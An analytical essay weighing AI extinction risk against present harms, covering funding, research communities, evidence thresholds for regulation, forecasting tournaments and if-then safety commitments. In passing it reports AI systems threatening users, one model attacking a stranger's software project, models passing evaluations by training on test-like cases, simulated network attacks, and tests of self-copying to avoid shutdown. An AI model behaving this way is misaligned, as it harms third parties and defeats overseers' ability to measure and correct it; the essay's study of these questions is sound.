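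Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks and published the letter that Gebru criticised. Their rebuttals vary in quality, and his affiliation is a reason to check them carefully.

They accept that investment rose sharply. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. This explanation is convincing for the industry as a whole and less so for individual companies. Dario Amodei helped found Anthropic to reduce the risk from AI, but he accepts that a company in the lead speeds up its rivals too. Gebru (2022) had complained of this in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, describing "a race to proliferate harmful systems" in the name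 of safety. At least one leading AI company therefore exists partly because its founders feared what AI might do. If its products cause harm, that fear has added to existing harms, which is a different objection from saying that it distracts people from them.

The rebuttal about executives relies on a comparison with tobacco and energy companies, whose bosses also dominated policy debates but usually played the risks down. Swoboda and colleagues infer that executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, whatever they say. The inference seems right, but the comparison is imperfect. A tobacco executive who admitted that cigarettes cause cancer was admitting to a harm the company had already done, whereas an AI executive who warns of extinction admits nothing about the products on sale. An essay in Undark also points out that repairing immediate harms would cost far more than giving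 the warning.

Executives have also argued the other side. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that present problems deserved full attention and was sceptical about predictions of what AI might become. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, co-wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023), one of the more detailed cases against making extinction a global priority. A company can profit from either position, since fear makes its products sound powerful and reassurance makes new rules less likely. The speakers' interests are therefore a poor guide to whether the risk is real.

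Buolamwini proposes a better test of sincerity, which is whether companies hold back the tools they say they fear. OpenAI did something close to this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It gave up more by doing so than it would have by signing a statement, but one cancelled model does not show that the whole industry is sincere.

The evidence is thinnest on how companies steer public discussion. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. But Google was responding to a scandal it could not ignore, and a company can silence its staff while its chief executive gives speeches about extinction. Settling the matter would require a count of what companies say in speeches and lobbying meetings.

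The best rebuttal from Swoboda and colleagues is that politicians still act on existing harms. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it could burden the state's AI companies. In 2025 he signed one law on how the largest developers manage catastrophic risks and another on companion chatbots that talk to children. But at the international AI Safety Summit that Britain held in 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a global meeting should be expected to deal with global dangers, just as climate summits spend little time on local air pollution. That is fair for one summit, but less so if governments then hire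 experts only in those dangers.

The second premise assumes that attention is limited, so one subject's gain is another's loss. Richards and colleagues defend it by pointing out that governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. Swoboda and colleagues answer that concern about one subject can also spread to others. A newspaper series about plane crashes might crowd out stories about road deaths, or it might make readers care more about both, and we would need evidence to know which.

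### What extinction headlines do to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention directly. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned each participant either to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

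The table shows how the ratings of people who read about catastrophe differed from those of people who read nothing. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of things Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
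| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people slightly more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first study, the headlines even slightly raised concern about immediate harms. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

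One result does support the critics. In the second study, people who read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The third study found no such drop. It deserves more weight because it was larger and had each participant rate every statement about each type of harm, rather than just one per type as in the second study, but a small effect could still exist.

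The experiments are weaker evidence about lawmakers and donors. A participant can rate both kinds of harm ten out of ten, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Reading five headlines is also very different from following the news for years. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the result leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. Hoes herself was cautious, saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A more relevant experiment would give half of a group of legislative staff a briefing about extinction to read, then ask the whole group to pick three of ten possible hearings.

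### Money, researchers and papers

Soon after the wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023, Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, made the first attempt to measure their effect on funding. Grunewald collected figures that year on Google searches, grants and new policies, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on this work for several of their rebuttals. Searches for most of the best-known critics and their organisations held steady or rose after the warnings. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

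These figures rule out a sudden collapse in support for the critics, but the warnings may still have reduced it. ChatGPT had made everything about AI more popular, so the critics might have received even more support if nobody had mentioned extinction. The grants also came only months after the warnings, and foundations can take longer than that to change their plans.

Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving has granted about as much for work on advanced AI as the ten foundations promised. Whether this left less money for people harmed by AI depends on what it would otherwise have funded. Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell, so it might well have funded mosquito nets instead, in which case the people who lost out were children in poor countries rather than people wronged by facial recognition. By contrast, when a public research agency splits a fixed AI budget between safety and fairness,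 every grant for one leaves less for the other.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, provide the best data on researchers. They used keywords and a language model to search 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 combined the two. These near-equal numbers make it hard to argue that safety has left ethics short of researchers. Both fields together make up only 6% of the papers, so a new safety researcher could easily have come from elsewhere in AI research.

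The count is rough. "Safety" here includes work on making ordinary models more reliable, so the number of papers on loss of control is much lower than 2,874. But Roytburg and Miller also left out papers that had appeared only online, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

They also found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. About 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, so most of the links could disappear if a few people changed jobs. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Still, it means many people who study deceptive models have never worked with anyone who studies wrongful arrests. That may do more damage than competition for grants, since each side then learns about the other mostly from public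 quarrels. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says some of these quarrels escalated into personal confrontations, and treats money as only one cause of the divide.

### What people harmed now are owed

Even if safety research took no money or time from anyone, people harmed by AI today could still have a stronger claim to new funding. Buolamwini makes this argument in The Markup's *Unmasking AI and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (2023) by listing Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid, all falsely arrested because of AI, along with "others whose names may never make headlines". In another passage from her book, she calls existing systems more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real".

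The usual reply is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. Suppose a $1 million project lowers the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one in a billion. On average it saves eight lives, which compares well with most charities. If it lowers the chance by only one in a trillion, it saves less than a hundredth of a life on average, and almost any other use of the money would be better. Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth, just as nobody has measured how productive safety research is in general. The calculation is a good reason not to dismiss the larger harm, but it cannot show that a particular project deserves the money more than Randal Reid's lawyers do.

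Richards and colleagues compare the case for prioritising extinction risk from AI with Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite punishment in hell makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists. The objection is fair against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but much weaker against someone who thinks the chance is a few per cent, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. Richards and colleagues would let the research continue but rank it below work on climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

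Buolamwini's argument makes it easy to confuse whether victims are known with whether there will be any. The three men are known, but next year's victims of facial recognition are as anonymous as the possible victims of a loss of control. The difference is that facial recognition will almost certainly have victims next year. That certainty should count heavily in their favour, and multiplying each harm by its probability already includes it. Someone who discounts a future harm because it is uncertain, and again because its victims are unknown, counts the same uncertainty twice.

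People who have already been wronged also have a claim to redress, which does not depend on where money would do the most good. If police jail a man overnight because of a faulty match, they owe him something, and perhaps the company that sold the software does too, even if the same money could save ten strangers elsewhere. But this obligation falls on those who wronged him and on the courts and legislators who can make them compensate him. It is much less clear that a charitable donor owes him more than it owes a child with malaria. The claims of present victims are therefore strongest against companies and governments, and governments can often meet them through the law without reducing anyone's research budget.

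It also matters who bears each harm. In HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), the philosopher Émile Torres argues that rich and powerful people worry about extinction because it would kill them too, while smaller harms fall mostly on people they never meet. This is a good reason to expect that powerful people will spend too little on harms they will never suffer. It does not show that extinction matters less, since Torres accepts that marginalised groups would die along with everyone else. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to the usual lists of existing harms, arguing that they fit poorer countries badly. Kenya, for example, had misinformation wars before large language models arrived.

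Some safety work harms people directly. Hanna and Bender point out that companies build chatbot safeguards by paying contractors to label disturbing material, work that can be traumatic and is usually badly paid. A funder who wants safer models could require decent pay and psychological care for these workers. This would cost money, but the funder could do it without deciding how to weigh present harms against future ones.

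### Whether researchers should fix today's systems first

A more practical version of the objection is that researchers should first show they can fix today's systems. On this view, researchers who cannot stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice are unlikely to control a far more capable system, and fixing the chatbot would at least help some people. The demand is attractive because researchers can meet it now and outsiders can check the result.

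Work on existing harms can produce measurable results, sometimes clearer than any that most safety researchers can point to. In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and of lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. The companies soon released new versions that cut the error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points.

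But police arrested Randal Reid in 2022, after those improvements. A better program produces fewer false matches, but it cannot stop a detective from treating a match as proof. Many existing harms depend on how people use a system, and they may continue even when the model has no fault left for a safety researcher to fix. Reid's arrest does not show that nobody can train a model to be honest. Researchers also cannot wait until every existing harm is gone, since fraud and discrimination are much older than computers and will probably never fall to zero.

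The demand is more reasonable for faults in the models themselves, where the two aims often overlap. The table sorts some examples, several of them from Richards and colleagues, Swoboda and colleagues, and Roytburg and Miller. How much each example would help is a matter of judgement.

| Work | Effect on existing harms | Effect on long-horizon risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI agents within the tasks people give them | Protects strangers' accounts and software | Helps if the training carries over to more capable models |
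| Detecting manipulation by AI | Protects people from fraud | Helps until a system can manipulate people without their noticing |
| Explaining a model's decisions | Gives a refused borrower grounds for an appeal | Could expose a hidden goal, though probably with different tools |
| Removing biased text from training data | Can reduce discrimination | Probably very little |
| Restricting who may download a model | Can hinder outside checks and protect monopolies | Makes a dangerous system harder to copy |
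| Compensating people wrongly arrested | Helps them directly | None |

The first row has become much more important since 2023, when the critics Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. That comparison no longer fits systems that carry out research and break into computers. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a stranger's software project was both an attempt at an ordinary crime and the kind of behaviour that people who fear a loss of control had predicted. Training that reliably prevented such attacks would satisfy both sides.

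A quick fix may not carry over to strong AI, and it may not help many people today either. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on cases like those in the test improved its score without reducing misbehaviour in broader audits. Fixes for discrimination can fail in the same way. An engineer might train a hiring program to ignore the word "women's" on an application, and the program might then mark down graduates of women's colleges instead. A funder could therefore ask any researcher, whichever problem they work on, to show that a fix still works in situations the training left out. This is a better demand than asking researchers to fix today's systems first, because it favours methods that might last and exposes ones that only improve a score.

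The overlap has limits, because a method that keeps present agents honest might fail on a system that understands how people check it. Somebody has to study that case, even though the work helps nobody this year. The fifth row describes a real conflict. Richards and colleagues worry that limits on publishing models would make companies less transparent and entrench monopolies, which are among the existing harms that Gebru and colleagues list.

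### Whether to join the two kinds of work

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped lead a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, argues that treating existing harms and future risks separately is like "tying one hand behind our back". Any sensible regulation of AI has to deal with both. Choices made now can also limit or expand what regulators can do later. For example, a law requiring companies to report harm done by chatbots would give regulators staff, legal powers and habits they could use when a much stronger system went wrong. Price accepts that time and money are limited, but thinks this is a reason to address the risks together, since specialists who ignore each other waste effort.

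This argument is more persuasive about institutions than about budgets. An office that investigates incidents can handle both kinds of harm, but a funder with $10 million still has to decide how much goes to compensation and how much to research on deception. One workable approach is to fund work that serves both aims first, then debate openly how to spend the rest.

Some critics of safety work also take long-term risks seriously. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) do so in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, but they want the debate to centre on holding companies accountable. On the safety side, Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with present problems could help prevent extinction.

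Roytburg and Miller want the two communities to share research programmes and conferences. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) suggests instead that merging the communities or their philosophies may be neither possible nor desirable, because separate groups can follow independent lines of inquiry. It treats work on shared problems as a different way to connect them. The two groups could, for example, test the same model while disagreeing about what AI will do decades from now. This seems the better plan, because groups with different assumptions are less likely to miss the same fault, just as two safety methods protect better when they fail for different reasons.

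A more ambitious argument is that the two subjects are not separate. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken a society until it cannot recover from a shock. For example, years of faked videos might leave people unwilling to believe anything their government tells them. If an AI-assisted attack then cut off the electricity for a month, they might ignore the instructions that would have kept them alive. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that present harms could make other existential risks worse.

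If that view is right, some work on existing harms is also work on long-horizon risk, and funders who care only about catastrophe have been neglecting part of their subject. But nobody has shown how likely such a collapse is. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* calls itself a first step and leaves estimates of relative likelihood to later research. The idea also becomes less useful if every harm counts as a step towards disaster. Researchers could narrow it by asking which harms make it harder for a society to notice a serious failure or recover from one. Faked news and heavy dependence on a single company's systems seem likely candidates. A wrongful arrest probably isn't one, but the person arrested still deserves help.

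## How much evidence to require before acting

A funder who backs the wrong project loses a grant, but everyone has to live with a bad law. Governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma".

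The dilemma is worse for AI than for most technologies because the best systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to write and put into effect. A government that waits for conclusive evidence before it starts drafting will act years after it has that evidence. Companies also hold much of the evidence, such as the results of their internal tests.

### What the right threshold depends on

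How much evidence to require before acting depends on what the action would cost and how much loss it would prevent. Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would cost AI companies $10 billion and, if the danger is real, prevent a loss of $100 billion. The rule is worth having if the danger has more than a 10% chance of being real, because 10% of $100 billion is $10 billion. If people could repair half the damage afterwards, the rule would save only $50 billion and the threshold would rise to 20%. If the loss were instead $10 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.1%.

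The government could also wait for better evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and a study due in a year will settle the question. If the danger is real, it might strike before the study is finished. Suppose also that only $1 billion of the rule's cost falls in the first year, so repealing the rule after a reassuring study would save the other $9 billion. The table gives the average cost of each policy.

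| Policy | If a real danger has a 10% chance of striking within the year | If it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Wait for the study, then act if the danger is real | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| Pass a permanent rule now | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Pass a rule now and repeal it if the danger is not real | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule as long as a real danger has less than a 40% chance of striking before the study is finished. A rule that the government would actually repeal is better than waiting or a permanent rule in both columns. People who fear early regulation doubt that the government would repeal it, because officials and established companies get used to a rule and defend it.

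A year of waiting also helps only if somebody spends it collecting evidence. A government would learn almost nothing from a quiet year, just as NASA learned very little from 24 safe shuttle flights. No single study will settle whether strong AI is dangerous, so the real choice is less clear than the one in the table. But people who argue about AI laws usually disagree about one of these numbers, even when they talk only about "evidence".

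### The case for a high threshold

In September 2024, Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue developers that broke the rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Newsom as writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had told him that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he also objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a small model used for something dangerous could do as much harm.

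Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers stated the standard more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that the risks addressed by "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. In the example above, that means a policy that costs a lot and is hard to repeal, so it makes sense to ask for more evidence before adopting it. They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it. For example, if a chatbot's advice on making a poison is no better than a library book's, banning the chatbot won't prevent any deaths.

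Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they announced in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in April 2025. They do not think AI is unimportant. As Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, they place it in a line with electricity, the car and the internet. Their argument about evidence goes as follows:

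1. A probability is well founded if it comes from many similar past events, as with car accidents, or from an exact model, as with poker.
2. Nobody has either for an AI catastrophe.
3. Estimates of the risk are therefore personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.
4. So governments should not multiply such an estimate by the size of the loss to decide what to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty, and to prepare for catastrophes in general by building resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover. They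 also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. For example, a law that let only two companies build advanced AI might increase inequality and leave everyone dependent on those two.

If they are right about probabilities, the 20% in the example has no basis and nobody can use the table. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to choose a policy. Never acting has a lower expected loss than a permanent rule only if the chance of danger is below 10%.

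### The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and his colleagues made a similar objection in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They accused Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that anyone uncertain enough about a danger should act as if it definitely did not exist.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that speculative risks form a separate category. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a risk that is not speculative, yet forecasters have to rely on judgement there too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten. This is a good objection to drawing a sharp line between the two kinds of risk, though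 estimates for AI are even further apart. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI is the harder case but calls this a difference of degree.

Alexander and his colleagues compare the dispute with one from early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" pointed out that the world rarely changes so fast. The growthers were right, and countries that had waited for certainty lost weeks. But this is one case, chosen after the outcome was known, and Alexander and his colleagues also mention the panic over Halley's comet in 1910, when nothing happened. The growthers could also count people who were already ill. People who extrapolate AI's abilities can chart a similar trend in what models can do, but they have no such data on catastrophes.

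One argument for acting early is that people often regret having waited, even when the crisis was decades away. For example, doctors wish that earlier doctors had prescribed fewer antibiotics, now that some bacteria resist almost all of them.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how quickly AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and pointed to a hospital program for detecting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. Alexander and his colleagues replied that 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. In their counter-reply, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that even when people can access a tool instantly, building it into how they work still takes a long time. They also say they find it hard to compromise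 with their critics because the two sides start from different ideas of how technology changes society.

How fast AI develops and spreads determines which column of the table applies. If AI spreads over decades, governments will probably see the evidence in time. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, which would make waiting much more dangerous. Slow adoption also gives little protection against some risks. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to the essay, treats biological attacks as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and a single attacker does not have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt AI.

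### Biased evidence and rules that produce more of it

Casper and colleagues have a different objection to a high threshold. They argue that the evidence available to governments is biased. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening its users. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on its causes, so other developers could not learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily count how often a model insults a group of people, but they need much subtler tests to tell whether it describes that group less favourably than others. A government that acts only on what researchers have measured will keep neglecting the harms that are hard to measure.

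Industries have also used demands for evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues print three quotations and ask the reader to guess which come from debates about AI. In one, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, in 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of climate change "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third, from Lofgren's letter about SB 1047, is hard to tell apart from the others. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

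The tobacco case is a weaker precedent than it looks. By 1965 researchers had been comparing the death rates of smokers and non-smokers for more than a decade, so the doctor was asking for more evidence when there was already plenty. Nobody has comparable data on loss of control. The ozone case is a closer parallel. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in spray cans could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But the chemists could test the key reactions in a laboratory, which nobody can do with strong AI.

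Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani's article. Five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI laws might affect, including Meta. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that some affiliations were missing but did not name them. These ties are a reason to read the article carefully, though they do not make its argument wrong. The complaint about its milestones is more serious. The first milestone is a list of AI risks that covers the important ones, but a large database of AI risks already existed when the article came out. If nobody can tell when a milestone has been met, opponents of a law can always claim that it has not.

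Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with their AI systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label is cheap and tells people what they are eating.

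"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, such as registering the largest models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. According to the paper, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine fully and five partly, while Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a government institute that studies AI risks.

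Some of the measures would also correct a bad incentive. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because an email from a worried engineer can lose them a lawsuit years later. Companies that follow this advice will have less evidence about their own products. If the law requires every company to document its risks, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent.

Companies might object that the paperwork is a burden or a first step towards bans. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of it, and that bans would follow only if the information persuaded legislators that they were needed. This is mostly convincing, but the documents are useful only if the tests behind them are. A company could comply by reporting a 98% refusal rate on a test that measures nothing important. Process rules also prevent few disasters by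 themselves. They are useful mainly because they are easy to repeal and produce evidence sooner.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues demand strong evidence only for highly committal policies. They also call for incident reporting and want governments to look into transparency requirements. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about whether the law should compel companies to provide the evidence now.

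### What the law has adopted

The main laws passed since the veto mostly follow the second approach. A year after rejecting SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Each developer decides how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

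The European Union goes somewhat further. Its AI Act came into force in 2024, and in 2025 it published a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Developers of the most advanced models have to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. More than two dozen companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the code by December 2025. Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to assess in detail whether any of these laws had made AI safer.

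Someone who supported the veto of SB 1047 can consistently support SB 53, which is cheaper and easier to undo. But legislators will still have to decide when the reports justify stricter rules, which requires some idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

### Whether forecasts can supply the missing evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to subjective probabilities would matter less if some forecasters had proved reliable. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction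 by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved by September 2025, including questions about AI's results on four benchmarks. The table gives its figures for the probability each group had assigned to the results that occurred.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
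|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it, so anyone who had trusted the two groups equally about the speed of AI should now lean towards the experts. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse, for example, on the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters did much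 better than members of the public, but no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or current trends would continue.

The institute also compared people's accuracy about the near future with their estimates of risk by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. A government therefore cannot use forecasters' track records to choose between 3% and 0.38%. The comparison covers only 38 questions, many about things that change slowly, and more answers will be known in 2030.

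*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, since nobody can build a track record of predicting AGI itself. Practice can improve forecasts. In an earlier experiment by computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, machine learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first, but the researchers were better calibrated by the second year. The tournaments would give governments earlier warning of what AI can do, though not necessarily of how dangerous it is.

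### Why near-term evidence settled so little

In spring 2023 the institute tried to find out what evidence would bring the two sides closer to agreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). They recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the same charitable movement had suggested the worried experts, so these were not a random sample of people who study AI.

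The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant put in 31. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

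The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair. This is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could move people further. Another of the strongest questions asked whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations like this. Questions about progress in alignment research mattered most to the worried group. AI's effect on the economy, though often debated, mattered little to either group.

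The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. Both thought AI able to outperform people at almost all valuable mental work would probably exist by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics didn't expect this until 2450.

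People who disagree this much about the risk can still agree on some laws. A law that costs $10 billion and is certain to prevent a $10 trillion loss is worth having if the probability of that loss is above 0.1%, so even the median sceptic, who puts it at 0.12%, should narrowly support the law. If the law removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be 10%, and only the worried group would support it. Support for a law can therefore depend as much on how well it works as on the probability of the catastrophe.

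### Thresholds agreed in advance

People who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on what they would do if they saw a particular result. In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises a specific response to a specific observation:

1. It names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.
2. It chooses a test, and a result that would count as a sign of that ability.
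3. It states what it will do if the sign appears, for example restrict access to the model or stop developing it.
4. It runs the test on each new model, ideally with outsiders checking.

A company that makes a safety commitment before it knows which of its products will be delayed has less reason to argue about the evidence afterwards. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks built largely on such commitments. Some of the commitments have had an effect. Several developers added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that their new models had crossed a threshold. This standard requires much less evidence than proof that the models were dangerous.

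The frameworks are hard to compare, though, because each company chooses its own signs and often tests for them in private. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for every company, but companies could still set stricter ones.

The proposed test for hacking is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed beforehand. In the cited tests, no model before 2026 had done so. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Mythos 5, succeeded in six of ten. OpenAI had a threshold for hacking, treated GPT-5.5 as having crossed it and added safeguards. Anthropic had no published threshold for hacking that required it to act,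 but it restricted access to Mythos Preview anyway.

A single lucky run can decide the outcome of the statistical test used by Anterola and colleagues, although they say the test prevents this, because any success at all puts the lower limit of their estimate above zero. The chance of crossing the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing it in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty, so a company allowed to choose the number would have a reason to keep it low.

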